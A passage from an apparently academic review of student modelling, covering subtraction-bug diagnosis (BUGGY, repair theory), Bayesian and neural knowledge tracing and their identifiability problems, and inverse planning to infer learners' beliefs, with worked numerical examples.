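Another solution is to make the steps smaller. In an early version of the algebra tutor, students typed the whole next equation, and the program had to infer the steps in between. This led to miscommunication, because the mistake might be in a step students were no longer thinking about, such as adding two fractions while moving a number across the equals sign. Anderson and colleagues replaced this with an interface in which students carried out each small step on the screen, and the miscommunication disappeared.

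A tutor can also require an intermediate step that people would normally leave unstated. In one problem in the geometry tutor that Aleven describes, a student can find an angle either because it is equal to the angle opposite or by subtracting the angle next to it from 180°. Both methods give the same number, so the tutor also requires the student to name the theorem. The name usually shows which method the student used, though a student could find the number one way and then name the other theorem. The tutor also lists in advance the quantities the student will need, to spare them a difficult search through the diagram. The record therefore shows how well students carry out a plan that someone else has largely made.

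Some early tutors imposed one interpretation and carried on. The LISP tutor also made students correct each error immediately, so their code never contained more than one error at a time. This made the search manageable but lost some evidence. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that students would sometimes have noticed the mistake themselves, given a little more time.

None of these methods reliably distinguishes a misunderstanding from a slip. LISP has two similar functions, CONS and LIST, and a student may type the wrong one because they don't know the difference or because their attention lapsed. If the student has used both correctly before, a slip is more likely. But the 1986 tutors ignored this history and explained every error as if it were a misconception.

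### Two children who answer 28

A teacher marking homework usually has only the answers. Suppose two children both answer 28 to 50 − 38. One always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, and so takes 0 from 8 in the units column. The other borrows correctly except when the top digit is 0, and then copies the bottom digit, as if 0 − *N* were *N*. Each child has a bug, which is a systematic wrong procedure rather than a careless slip.

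If the teacher sets 52 − 38, the child who takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26. The other child borrows and gets the correct answer, 14. The table lists two more bugs that researchers have observed.

| Procedure | 50 − 38 | 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 12 | 14 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 28 | 26 |
| Treat 0 − *N* as *N*, otherwise borrow | 28 | 14 |
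| Borrow, but forget to reduce the next column | 22 | 24 |
| Write 0 when the top digit is too small | 20 | 20 |

The two children would give the same answers on any worksheet of two-digit subtraction problems in which borrowing is needed only when the top units digit is 0. On a worksheet made up only of problems like 52 − 38, the child who thinks that 0 − *N* is *N* would appear to have no bug.

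BUGGY was an early program based on this idea. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) broke a skill such as subtraction into smaller procedures and wrote several faulty versions of many of them. The program could substitute one or more faulty versions, solve a set of problems with them, and compare its answers with a child's.

They describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. He could add small numbers correctly, perhaps by counting on his fingers. In longer sums, whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the units digit. When a word problem required him to add 2975 and 1828, he wrote 3191. In the units column, 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1. The tens made 9, the hundreds made 17 (so he wrote 1 again), and the thousands made 3. The teacher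 saw only the answer and concluded he had trouble with word problems as well.

Brown and colleagues also turned BUGGY into a game in which teachers tried to diagnose a simulated pupil. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5, and set two similar problems of their own. They concluded that when a column came to ten or more, the pupil wrote the sum of the total's two digits. In 17 + 5, the units make 12, so the pupil would write 3 in the units column and 1 in the tens. The program then tested the team with 21 + 39. Their theory predicted 51, but the pupil answered 15, because it was adding up all the digits regardless of column. The team had chosen problems so much like the original example that both theories fitted every answer.

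Asking children to show their working rules out more possibilities, but more than one method can still fit what they write. In 503 − 86, for example, the child has to borrow from a zero. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes two ways to do this. One child might treat the zero as a smaller borrowing problem and solve it before returning to the original one. Another might move left, turning each zero into a ten until they reach a digit they can reduce, and then move back to the right, turning the tens into nines. Both children make the same marks in the same order, however many zeros there are. VanLehn argues that children use the first method because it contains only one choice between alternatives, while the second contains two. He assumes that children learn at most one new alternative per lesson. He may be right, but his argument depends on a theory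 of learning as well as on what the children wrote.

### How bugs arise

Richard Burton later automated the diagnosis in a program called DEBUGGY. Researchers used it to analyse the work of thousands of children, and VanLehn reports 76 kinds of subtraction bug. He also stresses that a bug only describes a systematic error and does not explain it.

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) proposes that bugs can arise when a child who has forgotten or never learned part of a procedure reaches a step they believe they cannot carry out. A computer program would stop there, but the child improvises a way past the obstacle. The theory calls the obstacle an impasse and the improvisation a repair.

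The same gap in a child's knowledge can produce several bugs. A child who does not know how to borrow and has to take 8 from 2 might swap the digits, which gives the smaller-from-larger bug. They might instead think of two apples, reason that none would be left if somebody took eight, and write 0. Or they might abandon the problem.

Brown and VanLehn tested the theory by deleting rules from a correct subtraction procedure and having a program apply a small set of general repairs wherever the procedure got stuck. They gave the program checks that ruled out certain repairs, such as any that left a gap in the middle of an answer. They wanted it to produce the bugs that children have, but none that experts thought too absurd for any child to have.

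The program produced 33 procedures, of which 21 were known bugs, 10 had not been observed, one was correct and one was absurd. A child following the absurd one would borrow perfectly, even across zeros, but never get beyond the units column. Three months earlier, only 16 of the 33 had been known bugs, so the theory had predicted some bugs before researchers observed them.

But the catalogue contained 89 bugs by then, and the theory accounted for less than a quarter of them. For instance, it could not explain the child who thinks that 0 − *N* is *N*. That child borrows correctly in 52 − 38, so they know the rule for borrowing, and the theory gives no reason for them to get stuck on 50 − 38. Brown and VanLehn could have added more powerful repairs, but they refused because the theory could then have fitted almost any data. Their restraint makes the theory's successes more convincing.

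### Bugs that come and go

If bugs were fixed beliefs, a child should make the same mistake every time, but only some children do. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that children who had the same bug throughout a test often still had it two days later, and some had it six months later. Others switched between bugs, sometimes in the middle of a test and often without any teaching in between.

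VanLehn explains the switching with an example. Schools introduce borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A child may learn both descriptions, then get stuck on 365 − 109 because no column fits both. Borrowing from the next column gives the correct answer, 256, while borrowing from the leftmost gives 166. If the child adds ten to the 5 without reducing another column, they get 266.

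One child did all three on a single test, skipping the reduction on three problems, borrowing from the correct column on two, and borrowing from the leftmost column on seven. A researcher who looked only at those seven would have concluded that the child firmly believed in borrowing from the leftmost column. On VanLehn's account, the child had a stable but incomplete idea of where to borrow from, and coped in different ways when it failed. To recover the child's mental model, a researcher would need to find that incomplete idea, and the variation between answers is useful evidence of it.

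Repair theory predicted this kind of switching before anyone had found it, which counts in its favour. But the prediction depended on an added assumption, that children switch between different repairs for the same impasse. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged that if the prediction had failed, they could have blamed this assumption, so the prediction was not a strong test of the theory.

One study that VanLehn cites shows how common stable bugs were at different ages.

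| School year (US) | Stable bug | No bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Fourth grade | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Fifth grade | 13% | 60% | 27% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. It presumably includes children who switched between bugs, made many slips or made errors that nobody could explain. A method that looks for one consistent procedure therefore could not account for about a quarter to a third of the children in each year group.

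VanLehn attributes the fall in stable bugs to the growing number of older children who know the correct method. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the share with a stable bug also fell among the children who were not free of bugs, from about 60% in third grade to 44% in fourth and 33% in fifth. Perhaps children with a consistent wrong method are easier to teach, because their teachers can see what is wrong, so the children still making errors in later grades are more often those whose errors are erratic. The figures cannot confirm this, since they come from different children in each grade.

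Repair theory has difficulty explaining stable bugs, where a child chooses the same repair every time. VanLehn suggested in 1987 that children sometimes learn from their own repairs. A child who gets past an impasse by borrowing from the leftmost column may remember the result as an example of how to borrow. He described this account as mostly speculation and had not yet simulated it. If it is right, testing children on problems they have not been taught to solve could give them the bug that the test then detects.

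### Mistakes nobody wrote down

The main limit of these methods is that they can find only the rules their designers wrote down. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a program that doesn't model how children copy out problems could never diagnose a child who misreads their own handwritten 9s as 7s. In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, Brown and VanLehn describe the catalogue behind BUGGY and DEBUGGY as deliberately ad hoc, because it explains each child's errors as a combination of bugs specified in advance.

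Anderson and colleagues reported that the rules for errors in the early tutors covered, at best, about 80% of students' errors. The rest were too rare and too far from the correct answer for the researchers to analyse. Correct methods can be missing too, so a model-tracing tutor will mark a student wrong for solving a problem in a valid way that its designers did not think of.

Writing more rules takes a lot of work. Aleven cites estimates of 200 to 300 hours of skilled labour for each hour of teaching. Longer lists also make false matches more likely. The 76 subtraction bugs form 2,850 pairs, and on a short test some pair may well reproduce the answers of a child who has neither bug. The researchers guarded against this by requiring a diagnosis to reproduce every digit of a child's answers on the whole test. But they also had to allow for slips, and each slip they excused made the requirement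 less strict.

Inverse planning avoids such lists by inferring what beliefs would make a learner's steps sensible. Large language models can also avoid them. A teacher can show a model a page of a child's sums and ask what rule the child is following, and the model may produce one that is in no catalogue. This advantage disappears if the model only chooses a misconception from a fixed list, because someone still has to write the list. The model may also, like the teachers in the BUGGY game, give a plausible explanation that fits the sums on the page but not the next one.

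For that reason, a high rate of agreement with teachers' labels would not be enough to show that a language model had found the child's procedure. A teacher and a model could both label 50 − 38 = 28 as taking the smaller digit from the larger, and both could be wrong. A better test would be to have the model write its proposed rule as a short program, then compare the program's answers with the child's on new problems. These should include some, like 52 − 38, for which the rival explanations predict different answers.

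## Estimating knowledge from right and wrong answers

A pupil who gets a problem right may have guessed, and one who gets it wrong may have slipped. Knowledge tracing therefore uses a series of answers that depend on the same skill to estimate whether the pupil has acquired it. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed the method in the early 1990s for Carnegie Mellon's programming tutors, in which model tracing already marked each step right or wrong. The method needs less information than a search for bugs but also reveals less about the pupil. It would record only a wrong answer for each of the two children who answered 28 to 50 − 38 for different reasons.

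### Four numbers for each skill

The original version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, is still among the most widely used. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and never forgets it once they have learned it. Four probabilities describe each skill. (The letters are the usual ones in this field, and *T*, *g* and *s* no longer mean the transition model, planning method and situation.)

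- Initial knowledge, *L*, is the chance that a pupil knows the skill before the first attempt.
- The learning rate, *T*, is the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill learns it from one attempt.
- The guess rate, *g*, is the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.
- The slip rate, *s*, is the chance that a pupil who knows the skill answers incorrectly.

Researchers estimate these numbers from the answers of earlier pupils. The tutor then keeps a running probability *p* that the current pupil knows the skill, and revises it after each answer using Bayes' rule:

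after a right answer, *p* becomes *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after a wrong answer, *p* becomes *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

The pupil may also have learned something from the attempt, so the tutor finally moves *p* towards 1 by a fraction *T* of the remaining distance.

Suppose *L* = 0.25, *T* = 0.1, *g* = 0.15 and *s* = 0.05. A right answer on the first attempt raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.68, and allowing for learning brings it to 0.71. A wrong answer on the first attempt lowers *p* from 0.25 to 0.02, and allowing for learning brings it to 0.12. Many tutors count a skill as mastered when *p* reaches 0.95, which here takes three right answers in a row.

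Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, tested the method on 25 students learning LISP. The students did at least 40 exercises, and the tutor then set extra ones, 23 on average, until it estimated that each student had at least a 0.95 chance of knowing each of 35 rules. Predicted accuracy at each step of the required exercises correlated fairly well with actual accuracy (r = 0.71). But students who had needed more exercises did worse in a later quiz (r = −0.44), which should not have happened if everyone had mastered the rules.

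Part of this may not have been due to the model, since the quiz used different software and some students may have revised harder. But the tutor also used the same four numbers for every student, so it probably overestimated what the slower ones had learned. Corbett and Anderson also suggested that some students had learned different rules from the ones in the program. The first LISP exercises use simple lists, so a student with an everyday idea of a list, who hasn't grasped that a LISP list can contain other lists, could get them all right despite having the wrong mental model.

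### Two classrooms with the same learning curve

Bayesian knowledge tracing also predicts how a whole group's accuracy will improve. A pupil who still doesn't know the skill at attempt *n* must have started without it and then failed to learn it *n* − 1 times, which has probability (1 − *L*)(1 − *T*)^(*n*−1). Pupils who know the skill answer correctly with probability 1 − *s*. For those who don't, the probability is *g*, which is lower by 1 − *s* − *g*. Therefore:

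P(correct on attempt *n*) = (1 − *s*) − (1 − *s* − *g*)(1 − *L*)(1 − *T*)^(*n*−1)

The guess rate and initial knowledge affect this curve only through the product (1 − *s* − *g*)(1 − *L*). So the curve depends on three quantities (*s*, *T* and this product), although the model has four parameters. Raising the guess rate and lowering initial knowledge so that the product stays the same does not change the curve.

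Suppose two classrooms both have *s* = 0.05 and *T* = 0.1. In the first, *L* = 0.25 and *g* = 0.15, so the product is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In the second, *L* = 0 and *g* = 0.35, so the product is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both classes get 35% of answers right on the first attempt, 41% on the second and 46% on the third, yet a quarter of the first class knew the skill before they started and nobody in the second class did. The difference matters to a tutor because a pupil's estimated probability of knowing the skill reaches 0.95 after three right answers in a row with the first set of parameters, and after six with the second.

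Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, drew attention to this problem with three sets of parameters that produced practically the same curve. Initial knowledge was 56% in the first set, 36% in the second and 1% in the third. A typical pupil would need eight more attempts under the third set than under the first to be 95% likely to know the skill. Beck and Chang called this a fundamental problem of student modelling, and concluded that even large amounts of performance data could not determine the parameters without prior beliefs about how pupils learn. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, derived the formula for the curve, which explains where the equivalent sets come from.

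### What the average leaves out

An average curve doesn't show which pupil gave which answers. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that whole sequences of answers do identify all four parameters under mild conditions. The two classrooms show why. For every 100 pupils in each classroom, the model predicts the following numbers for each combination of first and second answers.

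| First two answers | A quarter know the skill at the start | Nobody knows it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 25 | 14 |
| Right, wrong | 10 | 21 |
| Wrong, right | 16 | 27 |
| Wrong, wrong | 49 | 38 |

In the first classroom, a pupil who gets the first problem right probably knew the skill already and has a 72% chance of getting the second right, compared with 24% for a pupil who gets the first wrong. In the second classroom, every right answer to the first problem is a lucky guess, so the chance of getting the second right is 41% whether the first answer was right or wrong.

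A little algebra shows that this holds beyond the example. Each gain along the learning curve is 1 − *T* times the previous one, so the first three points determine *T*, and with it *s* and the product. With those fixed, the chance of two right answers in a row falls steadily as the guess rate rises, so that chance determines *g*, and then *L* follows. The argument requires that some pupils start without the skill, that an attempt sometimes but not always teaches it, and that knowing it makes a right answer more likely. Doroudi and Brunskill relied instead on an existing theorem about hidden Markov models, a broader class of models with unseen states that includes this one. Van de Sande also states, in a 2017 revision, that the full model does not have the identifiability problem.

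So Beck and Chang's example correctly shows that the parameters cannot be identified from the average curve. They can be identified from whole sequences of answers, however, so Beck and Chang's conclusion about performance data in general does not follow. In *StanBKT*, Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) still refer to the model's "well-known identifiability issues".

Identifiable parameters can't always be estimated in practice. If each pupil answers only twice, the table has three independent proportions, which are too few to determine four unknowns however many pupils there are. Small classes are also a problem. In a class of 30, one would expect seven or eight pupils to get both answers right in the first case and about four in the second, and chance could easily hide that difference.

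Beck and Chang's own results show how wrong an estimate can be. They analysed about 1.95 million words that 360 children had read aloud to a computer tutor, and treated each of 3,532 different words as a separate skill. According to the standard fit, children would need 302 exposures to master "bought", 5,306 to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". The ambiguity of the average curve can't explain these estimates, because the program had fitted whole sequences. Scarce data probably contributed, since "twist" had the fewest readings of these three words and "bought" the most. The scoring was also noisy, because it came from a speech recogniser that often accepted misread words.

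When Beck and Chang gave the program rough expectations about the four parameters, the estimates for the three words fell to 24, 16 and 15. The new estimates of initial knowledge also matched word frequency better, as one would expect if children know common words first. But predictions for other children hardly improved. The usual measure, AUC, rose only from 0.614 to 0.620. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Predictive accuracy therefore barely helped to distinguish a believable account of the children's learning from an absurd one.

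Pradhan and colleagues' software reports a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best estimate, so researchers can at least see when the data don't constrain a parameter well.

### When a slip is no longer a slip

Doroudi and Brunskill argued that researchers had confused identifiability with a different problem they call semantic model degeneracy, in which the parameters that fit best may contradict what they are supposed to mean. For instance, if the guess rate *g* and the slip rate *s* add up to more than 1, pupils who know the skill are less likely to answer correctly than those who don't, and the tutor lowers its estimate of a pupil's knowledge after every right answer. Some researchers therefore require both rates to be below 0.5.

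Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, go further and require initial knowledge to be high enough that a wrong answer always lowers the estimate. This seems too strict, because in a class where nobody knows the skill, a pupil who gets the first problem wrong and sees the correction has had a chance to learn it, so the estimate should rise. Constraints of this kind can exclude nonsensical values, but they don't guarantee that the remaining values are correct.

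The model assumes that pupils switch from not knowing something to knowing it, which may be wrong, since they may improve gradually. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated pupils whose chance of a right answer rose a little with each attempt, then fitted the two-state model to their answers. Few of these pupils became reliably accurate within the 20 attempts, so the best-fitting "learned" state had a slip rate of between 0.41 and 0.45, meaning that pupils in that state still got over 40% of answers wrong.

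A tutor using these numbers would pass pupils far too early. When the estimated probability that pupils knew the skill reached 95%, the slow learners had on average a 49% chance of answering correctly and the fast learners 60%. Fitting the two groups separately did not help, as the figures fell to 45% and 56%. More data would not have helped either, because the program was estimating the parameters of a process that had not occurred.

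This can also happen with real pupils, where it is harder to notice. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) built a model in which knowledge grows with practice and decays at a different rate for each topic. They fitted it to the records of 25,000 learners on Junyi, a Taiwanese mathematics site. The forgetting rates correlated strongly with topic difficulty (0.83), which looks like evidence that the model had found something real.

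Kostanian and Beklaryan then shuffled the order of each learner's answers and fitted the model again. Forgetting depends on order, so the correlation between forgetting rate and difficulty should have dropped sharply, but it barely changed. They also simulated answers in which every topic had the same forgetting rate, and the fitted rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72. The fitted rates mostly reflected how often people got each topic wrong. Similarly, the slip rates in ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing correlated with difficulty at 0.80.

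The learners did forget, as their accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than 30 days. But only 2.4% of answers followed a gap of a day or more, so forgetting had little influence on the fit. For a version with two topics, Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that the forgetting rates are identifiable if learners' knowledge can be observed continuously and their schedule includes rests and periods of practising one topic at a time with varying intensity. A teacher could arrange a similar schedule, but pupils seldom follow one on their own.

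### Neural knowledge tracing

In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which drops the four parameters. A neural network reads a pupil's answers on all skills in order, condenses them into a list of numbers called its hidden state, and predicts whether the next answer will be right. Later versions use other kinds of network. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared several of them with older methods, including a simple formula that counts a pupil's past successes and failures on each skill. The AUCs were as follows.

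| Data | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Success and failure counts | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school mathematics (ASSISTments) | 0.567 | 0.709 | 0.750 |
| Korean test preparation | 0.571 | 0.623 | 0.628 |
| Australian university course | 0.514 | 0.711 | 0.772 |
| Taiwanese mathematics (Junyi) | 0.508 | 0.672 | 0.701 |

The network predicted best on all four, but its lead over Bayesian knowledge tracing varies between studies. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026), which also used ASSISTments data from 2009, reports 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing and 0.75 for a neural network, a gap less than half as large.

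Much of the networks' advantage seems to come from information about a pupil's general performance. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) found that the networks led mainly on the first two attempts at a skill. On the first attempt, deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.635 and Bayesian knowledge tracing 0.482. This makes sense because Bayesian knowledge tracing treats every skill separately and starts every pupil at the same *L*, so it cannot rank pupils who are new to a skill. The network can use their earlier answers on other skills.

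Researchers can give the older model some of the same information. Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* adds pupils' abilities and problems' difficulties in one extension, and infers which problems belong to which skill in another. These extended models came within 0.04 of the best AUC on seven of eight datasets. Researchers who want parameters with a stated meaning therefore lose fairly little accuracy, though they still need to test whether the parameters have that meaning.

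The networks' outputs also differ in meaning from those of Bayesian knowledge tracing, which gives the probability that a pupil knows a skill. A network gives the probability that the pupil's next answer will be right. If the slip rate is 0.2, even a pupil who knows the skill has only an 80% chance of answering correctly. Meng and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.80 to both outputs on the ASSISTments data, after smoothing the network's. Bayesian knowledge tracing would have let pupils move on in 89% of cases, and deep knowledge tracing in 11%.

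Researchers have also examined what the networks learn about how skills relate. In *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Learn Semantic Relations Between Knowledge Components?*, Karbasi, Saiedi and colleagues (2026) calculated how a right answer on one skill affected a trained network's prediction for each of the others. They compared these links with how similar the skills' questions were in meaning, which they measured in nine ways using a range of language models. Across three ASSISTments datasets, the match was weak and inconsistent.

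This is only partial evidence against the idea that the network has learned a map of the subject like one a teacher might draw. One skill can depend on another even when their questions look nothing alike, as long division depends on subtraction. The links may also reflect the order in which schools teach the topics, or which pupils tend to do well.

Other researchers design models whose internal states have a set meaning from the start. *DIKT* (2026) describes a network with an explicit state for each skill, which reached an AUC of 0.827 on the 2009 ASSISTments data and outscored the models its developers compared it with. Scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because that dataset contains duplicate rows that inflate every model's AUC unless researchers remove them. Still, the result suggests that labelled states need not make predictions worse. It doesn't show that a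 state labelled "fractions" tracks what a pupil knows about fractions, and Kostanian and Beklaryan's forgetting rates are a reason not to assume so from the label. A simple first test would be to shuffle the answers and see whether the states look just as meaningful, in which case they could hardly be a record of learning.

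## Inferring beliefs by inverting a model of planning

People's actions show what they expect to happen, if we know what they are trying to achieve. A driver who wants to stop at a line but brakes too late may think the brakes are better than they are. With a model of how people choose their actions, researchers can estimate what someone who lacks a skill believes instead, whereas knowledge tracing only estimates whether the person has the skill.

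An early example comes from manual control. Rouse and Morris describe a 1978 study by Jagacinski and Miller in which people had to bring a system to a target state as quickly as possible, using a control that pushed at full strength in one direction or the other. The fastest method is to push towards the target, then switch direction at the right moment. That moment depends on how fast the system is moving and how strongly it responds to the control. A person's switching points at different speeds form a curve, and Jagacinski and Miller used regression on these curves to infer people's internal models.

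Suppose a driver wants to stop a cart at a mark, and the brakes take 2 metres per second off its speed every second. From a speed of *v*, the cart needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, so at 4 metres per second the driver should brake 4 metres before the mark. A driver who brakes only 2 metres before it may believe that the brakes are twice as strong as they are. But a driver who knows how strong the brakes are and reacts half a second late will also brake at 2 metres, because the cart covers the other 2 metres in that time. Their behaviour differs at 8 metres per second, where the driver with the false belief brakes 8 metres before the mark and the driver with slow reactions brakes 12 metres before it.

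A whole curve is therefore more informative than a single switching point. But Rouse and Morris thought regression was suitable only when people perceive the display accurately and the response is very simple, and they found few such tasks. The researcher also has to know the person's goal, since a driver who is afraid of overshooting will brake early regardless of how well they think the brakes work. In Jagacinski and Miller's study, the inferred models differed systematically from the real system.

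### Scoring beliefs with Bayes' rule

Inverse planning applies the same idea to tasks with many possible actions. The researcher writes a planner, a program that takes a candidate transition model *T* and reward *R* and calculates how good each action would look to somebody who held them. (*T* and *R* have the same meanings here as they had for the thermostat.) The result is the action's value, *Q*(*s*, *a*). People don't always choose the action that looks best, so the planner converts values into probabilities, usually with the softmax rule:

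*π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a′*)), summing over every available action *a′*

If *β* is large, the person nearly always takes the best-looking action. If *β* is 0, they choose at random. Bayes' rule then scores each candidate by how probable it makes the recorded actions:

P(*T*, *R* | actions) ∝ P(*T*, *R*) × *π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × *π*(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × …

Suppose a computer user wants to move a cursor to the right but presses the left arrow three times. A user who understands the keys might press left by mistake with probability 0.1 each time, and one who believes the keys are swapped would press left with probability 0.9. We start by giving the swapped belief a probability of 5%. After the three presses, we multiply each belief's starting probability by the probability of those presses under that belief, which gives 0.05 × 0.9³ = 0.03645 for the swapped belief and 0.95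 × 0.1³ = 0.00095 for the normal one. The swapped belief now has a probability of 0.03645 / (0.03645 + 0.00095), or about 97%.

This result depends heavily on knowing the goal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user wants to go left, whatever they believe about the keys. A user with normal beliefs who wants to go left is just as likely to press left as a user with swapped beliefs who wants to go right. The table gives the probability of the swapped belief when the goal is known and when it is uncertain.

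| Left presses so far | Goal known to be right | 20% chance that the goal is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 13% |
| 2 | 81% | 17% |
| 3 | 97% | 17% |

Further presses would leave the last column at about 17%. A later section gives the general proof that beliefs, goals and planning methods can trade off in this way.

The calculation also assumes that each press is a separate decision. If the user's finger is resting on the wrong key, three presses are hardly better evidence than one. A real user would also see the cursor going the wrong way and might change their mind about the keys.

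### The student who walked past the Korean truck

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used inverse planning to infer beliefs and desires together. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot.

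Strictly, this is a belief about the present state of the world rather than about how the world works. The planner therefore has to keep track of what the student can see and how it changes his mind. For a single action, the calculation is:

P(*b*₀, *b*₁, *d*, *o*, *w* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*₁, *d*) × P(*b*₁ | *o*, *b*₀) × P(*o* | *w*) × P(*b*₀, *d*, *w*)

Here *w* is the actual situation, *o* is what the student sees, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, *d* is his desires and *a* is his action. Read from right to left, the formula starts with a prior over situations, beliefs and desires. The model then works out what is in the student's line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and calculates how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to take the action. Each truck has a value to him, and every step he walks subtracts a small amount from that value.

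The detour is informative because walking takes effort. Leaving aside the Lebanese truck, suppose that walking between the two parking spots lowers the student's utility by 1 unit each way. If he values Mexican food 9 units more than Korean, looking round the building is worthwhile when he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is over 20%. If he values it only 3 units more, the chance has to be over 50%. The same walk is therefore consistent with a strong preference and a low expectation of finding the truck, or a mild preference and a higher expectation. The model assigns a probability to each combination.

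Baker and colleagues tested the model against the judgements of 16 people, who watched animations of 73 such scenarios and rated the student's desires and initial beliefs. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path and had to work out where three food carts were. The researchers also tested two simplified versions of the model and a formula based on movement cues, such as whether the student was heading towards a truck. The table shows how closely the predictions of each correlated with people's average ratings.

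| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, though the movement cues predicted people's belief ratings almost exactly as well. Predicting from the cues required fitting ten weights in the first experiment and another 48 in the second, whereas the full model used the same principles in both.

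These results are about the observers. Baker and colleagues generated the paths by combining layouts, starting points and routes, leaving out five scenarios that made no sense for a rational student. They also chose *β* to fit the observers' ratings. Because there was no real student whose beliefs the model could get right or wrong, its agreement with observers cannot show that it recovers what an actor believes. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when walking to get food, in which case observers would usually be right. But they add that people may also assume others are rational in areas where they are not. The model and the observers would then agree but both be wrong about the actor.

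### What learners think an operation does

In their 2015 paper *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions*, Anna Rafferty, Michelle LaMar and Thomas Griffiths used inverse planning to recover the beliefs of human learners. A teaching game usually sets the goal, so the main unknown is what the learner thinks each action will do. In two laboratory experiments with a simple environment, their method recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers could. They also used it to give people feedback during a task and to analyse records from an existing educational game.

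Rafferty and colleagues later extended the method to algebra. A pupil who tries to solve 2*x* + 3 = 9 by moving the 3 across without changing its sign will write 2*x* = 12. The pupil has a false transition model, because they expect this operation to produce an equivalent equation. Model tracing could match the step to an incorrect rule, but inverse planning can also use the pupil's choice of step as evidence. The quickest way to start solving 3(*x* + 2) = 12 is to divide both sides by 3. A pupil who always multiplies out the bracket instead may doubt their ability to divide, though they may just be doing what their teacher showed them.

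In a 2020 study, Rafferty, Rachel Jansen and Griffiths found that the method's assessments of people's algebra were consistent with those of experienced teachers. This is useful, but teachers can confidently misdiagnose a pupil, as those who played the BUGGY game did.

The method still partly depends on listing mistakes in advance. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that Rafferty's algorithm can only choose from candidate beliefs that the researcher supplies. This list can be shorter than a catalogue of bugs, because one false belief may lead to many errors. But Rafferty and colleagues described modelling the misunderstandings as the bottleneck in applying the method to a new subject. For fractions, they took the misunderstandings from an existing set of production rules.

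### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

Reddy and colleagues wanted to estimate beliefs that vary continuously, such as how strong somebody thinks gravity is. They inferred these beliefs from the person's actions, assuming that the person acts almost optimally given those beliefs. They could not fit a transition model to what happened after each action, because the person may have expected something else to happen.

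Their planner uses the soft Bellman equation, which defines an action's value through the values of the situations it might lead to:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γV*(*s′*)], summing over next situations *s′*

*V*(*s*) = log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), summing over actions *a*

*π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))

*γ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *V* is a smoothed version of the best action's value, and the last line is the softmax rule with *β* = 1. In the arrow-key example, if the person expects the key they think is correct to be worth 2.2 and the other to be worth 0, then *V* is about 2.3. They press the key they think is correct with probability exp(2.2 − 2.3), or about 0.9.

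The transition model *T* in these equations is the person's own. Reddy and colleagues search for a *T* and a set of *Q* values that make the recorded actions probable and satisfy the soft Bellman equation for that *T*. Their program minimises the sum of the actions' improbability and a penalty for every violation of the equation.

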